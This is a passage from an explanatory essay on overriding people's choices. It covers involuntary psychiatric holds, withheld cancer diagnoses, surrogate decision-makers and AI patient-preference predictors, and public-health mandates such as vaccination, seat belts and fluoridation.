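For every 100 such patients, hospitalisation led to about one more death and two or three more people facing charges. The legal purpose of the hold is to prevent harm to the patient and to others, so in these cases it failed by its own aims.

The researchers looked for reasons. Patients who had jobs earned about $1,100 (19%) less in the quarter after the evaluation, perhaps because employers had treated an unexplained absence as quitting. Among people who had not recently stayed in a homeless shelter, hospitalisation raised shelter use by 1.5 percentage points in the following month. The researchers found no increase in outpatient treatment or in the collection of prescribed antipsychotics. The deaths built up over several months instead of clustering just after release, and hospitalisation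 clearly raised them among people with no diagnosis of addiction. Both findings are evidence against another plausible explanation, that patients lost their tolerance for drugs in hospital and overdosed when they came out.

The researchers repeated their main figures in Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), and their abstract for the American Economic Association's *Mental Health Care and Its Impacts* (2026) still says that hospitalisation "nearly doubles" both outcomes. Another version of the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is involuntary hospitalization working?* (2025), says that deaths "more than" double. The size of the effect on deaths is evidently less settled than its direction. The July 2025 report estimates 17 extra deaths a year in the county, but this assumes an effect of 2.4 points. The headline figure of 1.0 would give about seven.

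### What the study can and cannot show

The result is a marginal effect, so it does not apply to patients whom every physician would hospitalise, such as someone in the middle of a suicide attempt. A simple comparison of everyone hospitalised with everyone released showed no significant difference in deaths or charges. One possible explanation is that a benefit for the clear cases offsets the harm to the doubtful ones. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy say in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”* that it would be wrong to conclude that all involuntary hospitalisations do more harm than good, but they think the county overuses them.

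Allegheny physicians may also have hospitalised unusually many people after a 2012 shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital, in which a man whom staff had considered sending for evaluation shot nine people, killing two. Where physicians hospitalise fewer people, patients whose need for admission is doubtful are probably more seriously ill, and might benefit from it.

The fullest criticism comes from the writer Freddie deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. He has been an inpatient and, according to Welle, credits hospitalisation with saving his life. DeBoer points out that about 48% of hospitalised patients had a serious mental illness, against 29% of those released and 38% of the judgment-call group, and argues that sicker people would have done worse anyway. This would defeat a simple comparison of hospitalised and released patients,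 but the study's main estimate compares judgment-call patients with each other.

He also doubts that patients are assigned to physicians by chance. The researchers checked whether strict physicians saw different kinds of patients. Age, sex, past emergency visits and the reason for referral helped predict who was hospitalised, but not which physician a patient saw. The patients might still differ in some way the researchers could not measure, but that difference would have to exist between the patients of physicians on the same shift, because the researchers compared only patients who could have seen the same set of doctors.

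DeBoer's stronger objection is that doctors affect patients in ways other than admitting them. The emergency physician does not treat people on the ward, which removes much of this concern. But lenient physicians may also be unusually good at calming people and finding them help, and no test can rule this out. If they are, the study would still show that patients did worse when they happened to get a strict physician, but not that hospitalisation was the only reason.

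The method also assumes that strict physicians are strict with every kind of patient. A doctor who admitted anyone who mentioned suicide but released anyone who was merely aggressive would violate this assumption. The researchers found that physicians who were strict with one kind of patient tended to be strict with others, and that letting strictness vary with the reason for referral barely changed the results.

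Welle responded to the concern that the outcomes were rare by saying that if the sample were too small, the results would not be statistically significant. That only partly answers the concern, because when events are rare and estimates imprecise, the results that reach significance tend to overstate the effect. So the harm may be real but smaller than a doubling.

DeBoer's last complaint is that Aftab, whose headline said the study "upends our understanding of psychiatric holds", and other readers have applied its findings to commitment in general. The researchers agree that the findings don't apply to every commitment. But the findings still bear on proposals to commit more people, because a law that widens the criteria mainly adds doubtful cases, the kind the study examined. North Carolina's leaders seem to have drawn a similar lesson. *‘The story is always the same’* (Knopf, 2026) reports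 that they now want fewer unnecessary commitments and more voluntary treatment. In Allegheny County, the researchers are running a randomised trial that offers patients money, which they can refuse, to take long-acting antipsychotic injections. According to Stanford's *Can We Do Better Than Involuntary Hospitalization?*, the trial should finish by 2029.

### What patients say afterwards

Psychiatrists often say that patients thank them later, which would meet the later-endorsement test. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2009) followed 1,570 people admitted involuntarily to English hospitals. A year later, 40% of those interviewed thought the admission had been justified. Priebe and colleagues (2010) asked involuntarily admitted patients in 11 European countries whether the admission had been right. After three months, the share who said yes ranged from 46% to 86% across countries.

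The English figure comes from a minority of the patients. The researchers interviewed half of the 1,570 in the first week and 51% of those again a year later, which leaves about 400 people. About 160 of them approved of their admission. The share among all 1,570 is therefore between 10%, if none of the missing patients approved, and 85%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing patients probably approved less often than the others. People who were more satisfied with their treatment at the start were more likely to call the admission justified later, and dissatisfied patients have more reason to refuse an interview, though some of the missing patients had instead left hospital quickly or could not be traced. If 20% of the missing patients approved, the overall share would be about 25%.

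A patient's later approval is also hard to interpret when the treatment acts on the mind. A woman who no longer believes that her neighbours were poisoning her can judge her admission better than she could at the time. The override produced both her approval and her ability to see the facts. Her case differs from that of the prisoners in Chinese thought reform because others can check whether the neighbours were poisoning her. Approval is weaker evidence when the patient has mainly learnt that agreeing with the doctors gets him home sooner.

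The wording of the question also matters. Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed American patients at admission and again some weeks after discharge. Of those who first said they did not need to be in hospital, 52% later said they had needed it. But they were no more grateful for it, and those who had felt coerced still felt so. Like Dax Cowart, they could approve of the outcome without approving of the force. Feeling coerced may also affect patients later. Emanuel and colleagues cite a study by Jordan and McNiel in which patients who saw their admission as coercive were more likely to attempt suicide afterward.

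People who have been through one crisis can say what they want done in the next. The Mental Health Act 2025 gives patients in England and Wales more support in writing such instructions while they are well, and requires clinicians to consider them. A patient can ask in advance to be admitted even if she resists when the time comes, much as Odysseus asked to be tied to the mast. Doctors who admitted her would be following her wishes, provided they also take notice when she asks in advance to be left alone.

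## Deciding for patients: withheld diagnoses, surrogates and guardians

Few patients write down in advance what they would want. When they cannot speak for themselves, or when a doctor prefers not to ask them, someone else has to guess. Researchers have compared many of these guesses with the patients' own answers.

### What doctors thought cancer patients wanted

In the 1950s most American doctors avoided telling patients that they had cancer. In a 1953 survey of more than 400 Philadelphia physicians, only 31% said they always told patients the diagnosis. According to Tomori, Angelos and Bennett, in *Communication*, many preferred to use another word for the disease, and one physician described a patient who seemed healthy until he learned his diagnosis, then lost interest in life and soon died.

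In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported a survey of 219 doctors at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago, 90% of whom preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. The doctors said they had learned this from experience, but their answers to other questions suggested that emotion and prior conviction influenced them more. Doctors who never told patients also could not have seen how patients reacted to the news.

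Most patients who were asked said they would want to know if they had cancer. In 1950 the surgeons William Kelly and Stanley Friesen surveyed 100 people with cancer and 100 without it, and 89% of the first group and 82% of the second said they would rather know. Time reported that 85 of the cancer patients already knew their diagnosis, so some may have favored being told because they had come to terms with the news. That would not explain the answers of the people without cancer. Otis Bowen, a general practitioner in Indiana, asked 477 of his own patients, and 96.5% said they would want to know (Time).

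Some evidence favours the doctors. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* (Aljubran, 2010) cites national surveys from 1948, 1955 and 1962 in which only 60 to 64% of Americans agreed that a person with cancer should be told, and concludes that the public thought much as doctors did. But these surveys asked about "a person", whereas Kelly and Friesen asked people about themselves. People may think that they could bear bad news and that others could not. Aljubran also describes Saudi surveys that show a similar gap. Only 51% of hospital visitors would inform a patient with incurable cancer rather than the family, yet 113 of 114 cancer patients wanted to know everything. The comparison is loose because these were different groups, but it suggests how well-meaning doctors could withhold what they might have wanted to know themselves.

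Novack, Plumer and colleagues (1979), in *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, sent Oken's questionnaire to 699 doctors at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. Like Oken's doctors, they gave clinical experience as their main reason, so doctors had now cited experience for two opposite policies. They were less likely than Oken's doctors to say that research might change their minds.

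Better treatments and the patients' rights movement help explain why doctors began telling patients their diagnoses. They do not show that the doctors in Oken's 1961 study were right about patients, because most patients already wanted to know in 1950. On the evidence of the time, a doctor who never told patients their diagnosis was going against the wishes of more than eight in ten.

Doctors kept withholding prognoses after they had stopped withholding diagnoses. *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer Near the End of Life*, published by Elizabeth Lamont and Nicholas Christakis in 2001, reports a 1996 survey of doctors whose cancer patients were entering hospices in Chicago. The doctors said that if a patient wanted to know how long he had to live, they would give their honest estimate only 37% of the time. Miklos Arato, a Californian with pancreatic cancer, had ticked "yes" on a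 form asking whether he wanted the truth if he became seriously ill. His doctors did not tell him how few such patients survive, partly because he never asked and partly because they feared he would lose hope. His family sued after his death, and in 1993 the California Supreme Court sided with the doctors.

A policy of telling everyone would override a few people too. The physician Mack Lipkin defended withholding in *On Telling Patients the Truth* with the story of a distinguished philosopher who said he wanted to know the truth, except that he could not bear to hear that he had cancer. Some patients would also rather leave such matters to relatives. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) found this preference to be more common among Korean-American and Mexican-American people than among African-American and European-American people. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and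 prognosis* (Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues, 2004) found that 70% of people in Tokyo who wanted a full and prompt diagnosis would still accept the doctor's discretion.

A doctor can avoid both mistakes by asking each patient, before the results arrive, how much she wants to know and who should decide. If a patient chooses to let her son decide, respecting that choice does not override her.

### When the doctor never finds out

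Doctors still misjudge what patients care about. Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn argued in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012) that choosing a treatment requires an accurate "preference diagnosis" as well as a medical one. In their best-known example, as Dartmouth (2012) summarises it, doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients gave top priority to keeping the breast, but only 7% of patients named it as their top priority. A surgeon who relied on that belief might recommend a smaller operation to a woman who cared more about never going through cancer again. The percentages depend on how and when researchers asked the question, but the gap is too wide for wording alone to explain.

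Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, in *Patients' preferences matter*, call misjudging a patient's priorities a silent mistake because doctors seldom learn they have made it. Doctors often discover a wrong medical diagnosis when the patient fails to improve. But a patient who has the wrong operation for her priorities may recover well and never learn that she had another option.

Telling patients more can also change what they want. Fierce Healthcare reports another of their examples, in which 40% fewer men with benign prostate disease preferred surgery once they knew it could affect their sex lives. Acting on the men's earlier preference would have respected what they said, but they said it without knowing a fact that mattered to them. This is a mistake about means, like Lonnie's craving for milk, and the remedy is to tell the men and ask them again.

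### How accurately relatives predict

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies showing that a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to make a key decision when it arises. A surrogate, usually a relative, then decides for them.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Patients who could still decide for themselves read hypothetical scenarios, such as a severe stroke followed by pneumonia, and said which treatments they would want. Their surrogates separately predicted their answers. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no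 more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate.

Surrogates do clearly better than chance in the pooled figure, though they come closer to it in the hardest scenarios, such as those involving dementia. Some later writers say that surrogates do no better than chance. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, put their error rate at between one-third and one-half, and the upper end of that range equals chance on a yes-or-no question.

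The claim has more force if "chance" means something other than a coin toss. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of patients want a treatment and surrogates predict "yes" 70% of the time, but without knowing anything about the individual patient. They will still agree with the patient more than half the time:

(0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 58%

Researchers often report how far surrogates get from this figure towards perfect agreement, a measure known as kappa. For surrogates who are right 68% of the time, it is:

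(68 − 58) ÷ (100 − 58) ≈ 0.24

Surrogates can be right two times out of three and still add little to what anyone could guess from knowing what most people want. Someone who ignored the patient and always answered "yes" would be right 70% of the time. In a 2000 study of real patients, William Smucker and colleagues found that predicting the most common choice worked about as well as asking the surrogate the patient had picked.

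In a 1991 study by Allison Seckler and colleagues, almost nine in ten patients thought their relatives would represent their wishes accurately.

Surrogates seem to make mistakes partly because they consult their own wishes. In an experiment summarised in NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* (2024), Lauren Nicholas and colleagues asked 1,466 people what a husband or wife should choose for an incapacitated 85-year-old. When the patient had dementia and had left no instructions, 51% of those who would want their own lives prolonged recommended prolonging the patient's life, compared with 11% of those who would want only comfort care for themselves.

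Written instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it. Among survey respondents, 32% would have overruled a dementia patient's request for life-extending care, and 23% would have overruled a physically impaired patient's request for comfort care only. The respondents were members of the public, and people deciding for their own spouse may behave differently. Still, they knew the patient's wishes, and many preferred their own view of how such a person should live or die.

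### Do patients agree with themselves?

Studies that compare surrogates' choices with a patient's stated preferences assume that those preferences are stable. Prince and colleagues cite research suggesting that only 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care stay the same over time. A 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found somewhat more stability, with more than 70% of preferences stable in 17 of the 24 studies that had usable figures. Seriously ill people changed their minds less than healthy older people did, and wishes to refuse treatment lasted longer than wishes to receive it.

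A daughter who remembers exactly what her father told her three years ago may therefore still be wrong about what he would say now. This may explain some of the errors behind the 68% accuracy rate in Shalowitz's review, but not all of them, because the surrogates were generally predicting answers that patients gave at about the same time. It also limits the usefulness of an advance directive, which records what a person wanted when she signed it. The usual remedy is to ask again from time to time while the person can still answer.

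### Three legal standards and one patient

Suppose Ruth, who is 78, has had a severe stroke. She cannot swallow safely, speak in sentences or follow an explanation of her options. She might live for several years with a feeding tube, but she will die within weeks without one. She left no written instructions. Two years ago, after visiting a friend in a nursing home, she told her daughter, "I'd never want to live like that." Now she pulls at the temporary tube in her nose, but she smiles whenever her grandchildren visit.

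If Ruth could still decide, her decision would stand. If she had left a directive that covered the case, doctors would follow it. Neither is true, so the law has to supply a rule.

**Substituted judgment** requires the surrogate to decide as the patient would if she were able. It entered American law on end-of-life treatment through the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a 21-year-old in a persistent vegetative state whose father wanted to disconnect her respirator. In 1976 the Supreme Court of New Jersey gave little weight to remarks she had made to friends, but it let her family use their best judgment about what she would have chosen.

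In *Cruzan* (1990) the US Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that Missouri could require clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes before life-sustaining treatment was stopped. Nancy Cruzan had told a housemate that she would not want to go on living unless she could live at least halfway normally, but Missouri's highest court did not think this remark met the standard. The US Supreme Court's majority reasoned that the state could correct a mistaken decision to continue treatment but not a mistaken decision to stop. Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that a mistaken decision to continue could not be undone either, because it denies the patient the death she would have chosen. Later that year, after other friends came forward with their recollections, a Missouri judge let Cruzan's parents stop her tube feeding.

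New Jersey's approach would let Ruth's daughter refuse the tube on her mother's behalf, but Missouri would probably require more evidence than one remark about a friend. Because surrogates are often wrong, requiring evidence is reasonable, but Missouri's rule resolves every doubt in favour of treatment, even when the patient would have refused it.

**Best interests** is the standard in England's Mental Capacity Act 2005. Anyone deciding for Ruth must first presume that she has capacity, take all practicable steps to help her decide, and not treat an unwise choice as proof that she lacks it. If she still cannot decide, they must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, her beliefs and values, and the views of those who care for her. The Act does not rank these factors. Ruth's remark, her smiles and her pulling at the tube all count, but the decision-maker could still conclude that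 a few more years with her grandchildren would be best for her.

Judges have moved this standard closer to substituted judgment. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court said that the purpose of the test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view. In 2015 Mr Justice Peter Jackson visited a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness who was refusing the amputation of an infected leg. Although he found that the man lacked capacity, the judge refused to authorise the operation, largely because the man was so consistently against it.

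The **will and preferences** standard comes from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), which says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted this to mean that states may not take away someone's right to decide because she fails a test of mental capacity, and that they must replace substitute decision-making with support. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, those around her should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences, not on her best interests.

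So nobody would ask whether Ruth has capacity. People who know her would try picture cards, simple questions and different times of day, and then work out what her words and gestures mean. These might still conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler suggests that a person's "will" is her deeply held and fairly stable values, and that her "preferences" are what she is inclined towards now. On that reading, Ruth's remark expresses her will and should usually take priority over a passing preference. But her smiles might also mean that her will has changed, and the General Comment gives no way to tell.

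All three standards use much the same evidence about Ruth. They differ mainly in what they call for when that evidence is limited, or when what she seems to want looks bad for her.

### Supported decision-making

Under traditional guardianship, a court gives someone else the power to make a person's decisions, sometimes all of them and for life. In 2013 the parents of Jenny Hatch, a 29-year-old Virginian with Down syndrome, asked a court for guardianship of her. She was living in a group home and wanted to go back to living with friends and working in their thrift shop. The judge appointed the friends instead, for one year only, and told them to help her make her own decisions.

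Many places now have laws on supported decision-making. British Columbia has let adults appoint a representative since 2000, even if they could not meet the usual test for signing a contract. Texas passed the first American law on supported decision-making agreements in 2015, and many other states have followed. Under these agreements, a disabled person chooses a supporter, who gathers information, explains the options and passes on the decision, but has no authority to make it. Peru and Colombia have gone further by abolishing most guardianship of disabled adults.

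There is little evidence on how well these laws work. In 2013 Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell found almost no research on what supporters do or whether people decide better with their help. Most evaluations since then have covered small pilots. In one Massachusetts project, nine people with intellectual disabilities used supporters for everyday matters such as health care and money. Evaluators found no sign of abuse and reported that participants had become more confident. But the project had no comparison group and recruited people who already had someone they trusted. A supporter can also steer a person without either of them noticing. Nobody seems to have tested supporters the way Shalowitz's studies tested surrogates, by privately asking the person what she wants and comparing her answer with the supporter's report.

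Critics of the UN committee's position point out that some people, such as those in a coma, cannot decide even with support. Whoever "interprets" such a person's will is in practice deciding for her. Calling the decision hers is what Berlin condemned as impersonation, and it may remove the safeguards that apply when a guardian openly decides for someone.

Defenders reply that such cases are rare, and that states have used them to justify taking decisions away from millions of people who could manage with help. That is a good argument against making guardianship the norm, but someone still has to decide for the person in the coma. Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner gave a better answer in a 2010 paper for the Law Commission of Ontario. They proposed a separate status in which a facilitator decides for people whose will nobody can make out, under a duty to keep trying to understand them. This keeps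 the presumption of support while acknowledging that the facilitator is the one deciding. Canada took a simpler course when it ratified the convention in 2010, reserving the right to keep using substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances.

### Software that predicts what patients want

If relatives do little better than a guess based on what most people want, a computer could make that guess more systematically. In 2014 David Wendler, who had co-written the surrogate review, and Annette Rid proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their characteristics and what they would want in various medical situations. When a patient such as Ruth lost capacity, the program would estimate what people like her usually choose. Doctors and relatives could consider the estimate in their discussions, or follow it by default unless someone objected.

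Patients seem to favor using these predictors. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want doctors to use one if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. Critics object that relying on what other people of Ruth's age and religion choose does not respect her as an individual.

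To answer that objection, Brian Earp, Rid, Wendler and others proposed a personalised version, a large language model fine-tuned (trained further) on a patient's own emails, social media posts and medical records. Doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what the patient would want.

Nobody has yet shown that personalised prediction of patients' preferences works. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say that they have not finished or formally tested a prototype. They point to a similar tool that other researchers built with somewhat different methods, which reached an accuracy of up to 70.6%. Human surrogates scored slightly lower, at 68%, but the studies used different patients and questions, and the fairer comparison is with a program that always predicts the majority's choice.

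Earp and colleagues also cite a higher figure, about 85%, from a study outside medicine. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model and had it answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched about 69% of their answers. When the same people answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. The 85% is 69 divided by 81, and it is easily mistaken for the share of answers the model got right. Many of the questions offered more than two answers, so 69% was harder to reach than it would be for a surrogate answering yes or no.

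Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that better accuracy would not make a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) useful. If a patient's emails and records contain statements that bear on the decision, the predictor is unnecessary, and if they do not, it is unhelpful.

If they do, her family would do better to read them. Fine-tuning removes when she said something, whom she was talking to and whether she was joking, all of which matter. If Ruth had emailed her daughter about the nursing home, the email would be better evidence than a model's imitation of it.

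If the files contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer from patterns in its general training data, just as the population model draws on surveys. But the answer will sound as if it came from Ruth. Marchegiani thinks this is worse than the population model, because distressed relatives cannot tell whether the answer reflects Ruth's views or is a plausible invention. She proposes a search tool that would find a patient's relevant statements and show them word for word, with the date, source and context, sorted into those for and against a treatment. The patient's relatives and doctors would then decide how to interpret them.

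Earp and colleagues published their paper a month earlier and do not answer her directly, but parts of it bear on her argument. They say that any method of predicting an incapacitated patient's wishes, including asking a relative, is hard to check. Patients who die cannot say whether the decision was right, and those who recover may have changed because of the illness or treatment. They think the practical course is to put hypothetical cases to people who can still answer, and see whether the program or the relative predicts their answers better.

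This suggests a gap in the dilemma. A patient's files may contain no statement about feeding tubes but many faint hints, such as complaints about hospitals, a habit of refusing help, or a remark on a friend's funeral. No single hint would settle the question, but a model might combine them better than a tired relative could. Marchegiani could reply that this is still statistical correlation, not the patient's own view, but a daughter who says "Mum would have hated this" is also combining faint hints. The tests that Earp and colleagues propose could show whether a model combines them better than a relative does.

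Funer and Hempeler, following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, point out that signing a directive is an act of deciding and not merely evidence of what someone prefers, whereas even an accurate prediction would only be evidence. They would rather developers put more effort into helping people make these decisions while they can. The two approaches may be compatible. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion by other ethicists that a predictor could draft an advance directive for someone who is still well, who would then correct and approve it. The draft might influence her, particularly if she signs it without much thought, but she could strike out whatever the program got wrong, which Ruth can no longer do.

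## Overrides judged successful: vaccination, safety laws and state-led growth

Most of the overrides described so far went badly for at least some of the people concerned. Defenders of such overrides can point to cases with a much better reputation, such as compulsory vaccination, seat-belt laws and South Korea's rapid growth under a dictator. It is often hard to tell how much of the benefit came from compulsion, and some of these policies protected other people as much as the person compelled.

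### Vaccination and the protection of others

During a smallpox outbreak in February 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered every inhabitant without a successful vaccination since March 1897 to get one. Henning Jacobson, a Swedish-born pastor, refused, saying that vaccination had made him very ill as a child. The penalty under state law was five dollars. Jacobson argued that vaccinating someone who objected was "nothing short of an assault upon his person". In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two. It reasoned that nobody would have real liberty if each person could do as he liked with his body "regardless of the injury that may be done to others".

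That is close to Mill's principle, which lets society compel people to prevent harm to others. So the ruling did not endorse paternalism, and a smallpox order is at most a mixed case. Some vaccines protect only the person who gets them. Tetanus, for instance, does not pass between people, yet American states require the vaccine for school. But in that case the state overrules parents for the sake of a child too young to decide, which is easier to justify than overruling an adult about his own body.

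Shattock and colleagues estimated in a 2024 study for the World Health Organization (WHO) that routine immunisation had prevented 154 million deaths in fifty years, about 94 million of them from measles. Most families accepted vaccination willingly, so the figure does not measure what compulsion achieved. Vaz and colleagues (2020) compared 29 European countries and found that measles vaccination coverage was about 3.7 percentage points higher where vaccination was compulsory. That difference may understate the effect of compulsion, because governments are more likely to compel people when uptake is low.

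A few points can matter a great deal for measles. One case infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so to stop the disease spreading, at least 14 of those 15 people must be immune:

1 − 1/15 ≈ 93%

Since no vaccine works for everyone, health officials usually aim for 95% coverage.

### The last smallpox cases in South Asia

The severe form of smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. In the final stage of the campaign against it in South Asia, from 1973 to 1975, health workers searched for cases and vaccinated everyone living nearby. This worked better than trying to vaccinate the whole population, but it made each refusal more serious, since one unprotected household next to a patient could keep the disease spreading.

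The historian Paul Greenough found that American epidemiologists working for the WHO intimidated local health officials and used force in the smallpox campaign. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* repeats his example of health officials going to a tribal villager's house with police in Bihar in 1975, but adds that coerced vaccination was not common in South Asia. *Considering the "public" in public health* (Juran, Trivedi and Kolivras, 2017) concludes that the programme eradicated a global killer but violated people's rights through forcible vaccination and quarantine.

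South Asia's last smallpox patient, a Bangladeshi girl, fell ill in October 1975, and by 1980 the disease had been eradicated worldwide. The programme passes the own-aims test as clearly as any override could. On the comparison test, the people officials vaccinated by force benefited too, and their grandchildren never needed the vaccine. Nobody knows whether a few more weeks of persuasion would have been enough.

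Greenough suspected that the coercion left people hostile to later vaccination campaigns. Lowes and Montero's findings in Central Africa make that plausible, but nobody has measured the effect for smallpox. It would also be hard to separate from the effects of other overrides. For example, California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* describes how smallpox vaccinators in India met resistance from people who remembered the government's coercive family planning campaign.

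### School mandates in the United States

American states now enforce vaccination mainly by requiring proof of it before a child can enrol in school. In September 2025 Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, said he wanted the state to be the first to end all vaccine mandates. State law sets the requirements for measles, polio, tetanus and several other diseases. According to CBS News' *Florida drops bid to widen school vaccine exemptions*, no legislator filed a bill in 2026 to repeal those requirements.

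The health department can drop four other vaccine mandates on its own: those for hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. It held a public meeting on its plan to do so in October 2026. By 23 October, a legal petition from doctors had stalled the plan, as Pedersen (2026) reports in *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*.

Ladapo's argument resembles Jacobson's. The headline of CBS News' *Florida continues push to repeal four required vaccines for public, private schools* includes the phrase "Your body is a gift from God." Florida's pediatricians reply that lower vaccination rates endanger people who are too young or too ill to be vaccinated. Their argument is weaker for hepatitis B, which rarely spreads in classrooms, than for chickenpox.

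Meanwhile, vaccination has fallen without any change in the rules. WLRN's *Florida's surgeon general wanted to repeal vaccine mandates* (2026) reports that 88.9% of Florida's kindergarteners had completed their vaccinations in 2025–26, down from 93.3% in 2020, while religious exemptions had risen. Florida had recorded 155 measles cases by August 2026, compared with seven the year before. Sixteen states let parents refuse vaccines for reasons of conscience. Where parents only have to fill in a form to refuse, a mandate works more like a firm default, and its effect depends on how many parents still trust the advice behind it.

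### Seat belts

A driver without a seat belt mostly endangers himself, so seat-belt laws are a much purer case of paternalism than vaccination. In a 1984 Gallup poll, 65% of Americans opposed them. Britain's parliament rejected several bills before requiring people in front seats to wear belts from January 1983, initially for a three-year trial. Belt use rose from about 40% to over 90%. Parliament made the law permanent in 1986, after statisticians found fewer deaths among drivers and front-seat passengers.

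Critics predicted that drivers wearing seat belts would feel safer, drive less carefully and kill other people instead. The British figures gave this theory some support, because more pedestrians, cyclists and rear passengers died than the earlier trend implied. Cohen and Einav (2003) tested the theory on American data and found no significant evidence for it. They concluded that belt use reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had claimed.

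A rough calculation shows what to expect. The American road safety agency says a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 45%. Suppose a law raises use from 50% to 70%. If everyone's risk without a belt is 1, the average risk goes from

1 − (0.5 × 0.45) = 0.775

to

1 − (0.7 × 0.45) = 0.685

which is a fall of about 12%. Carpenter and Stehr (2008) found that such laws reduced traffic deaths among American teenagers aged 14 to 18 by about 8%. A smaller effect makes sense if the most reckless drivers are also the least likely to obey.

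The Massachusetts seat-belt law is an unusually good test of later endorsement. Voters repealed the state's first such law in 1986. The legislature passed another in 1994, and that November voters, who had now lived both with and without a law, voted to keep it. The vote does not show that every driver came to approve. New Hampshire has never required adults to wear belts, and a driver there who understands the risk and still dislikes the belt is Feinberg's hard case, though a law would burden such a driver very little.

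### Endorsement or habit?

Support for safety laws and similar rules often rises once they are in force. Ireland banned smoking in pubs in 2004, and support for such a ban among Irish smokers rose from 13% beforehand to 46% afterwards (Fong et al., 2006). There is a more detailed record of support for Stockholm's congestion charge, although the charge was meant to protect other people from traffic rather than drivers from themselves.

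Stockholm charged drivers to enter or leave the city centre from January to July 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. The charge then stopped, and in September residents voted on whether to bring it back. Only about a third had supported the idea before the trial, but 53% of those who voted yes or no were in favour. By 2011 support was around 70%.

The vote is good evidence for the charge, because residents had recently experienced the city with and without it, and the city could easily have left it off. However, several neighbouring municipalities, many of whose residents drove into Stockholm, held their own votes and mostly rejected it, so the result depended on whose votes counted.

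The later rise in support is harder to interpret. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016) surveyed people in Gothenburg, Sweden, before and after the city introduced a similar charge in 2013. Support rose there too, but people's beliefs about the charge's effects changed little, which suggests that they had not been won over by finding that it worked better than they expected. The researchers concluded that the main cause was status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever arrangement is already in place. In a 2014 referendum, 57% of Gothenburg's voters still opposed the charge, but the politicians kept it.

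Some of the approval that follows a new rule is habit, a mild form of induced endorsement. But habit also explains some of the earlier opposition, since people were used to having no congestion charge. A planner cannot consistently dismiss objections as status quo bias and then treat later approval as evidence that the rule was right. Better evidence comes from changes in traffic or deaths, together with a vote like Stockholm's, in which people could compare life with and without the charge.

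### Fluoride, a verdict reopened

In 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to add fluoride to its water to prevent tooth decay. Decay among children born there afterwards fell by more than 60%. In 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention listed fluoridation among the ten great public health achievements of the 20th century. Because tooth decay isn't contagious, the policy is paternalistic towards adults, and those who object cannot easily avoid their tap water.

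Fluoridation now seems to prevent much less decay than older studies found. The 2024 update of a Cochrane review estimated from studies done after 1975 that it prevents decay in about one baby tooth for every four children. Fluoride toothpaste became common in the 1970s, so most children now get fluoride anyway. But fluoridation can still have some benefit. Calgary, in Canada, stopped fluoridating in 2011, and seven years later about 65% of its seven-year-olds had decay in their baby teeth, compared with 55% in Edmonton, which had continued. Calgary voted in 2021 to bring fluoride back.

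In August 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. American cities aim for 0.7, and the programme said it had too little evidence to judge that level. The next month a federal judge, Edward Chen, ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 posed an unreasonable risk under the law on toxic substances. He said the margin of safety was too thin, though he did not conclude that fluoridated water was certainly harmful. The government appealed. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025.

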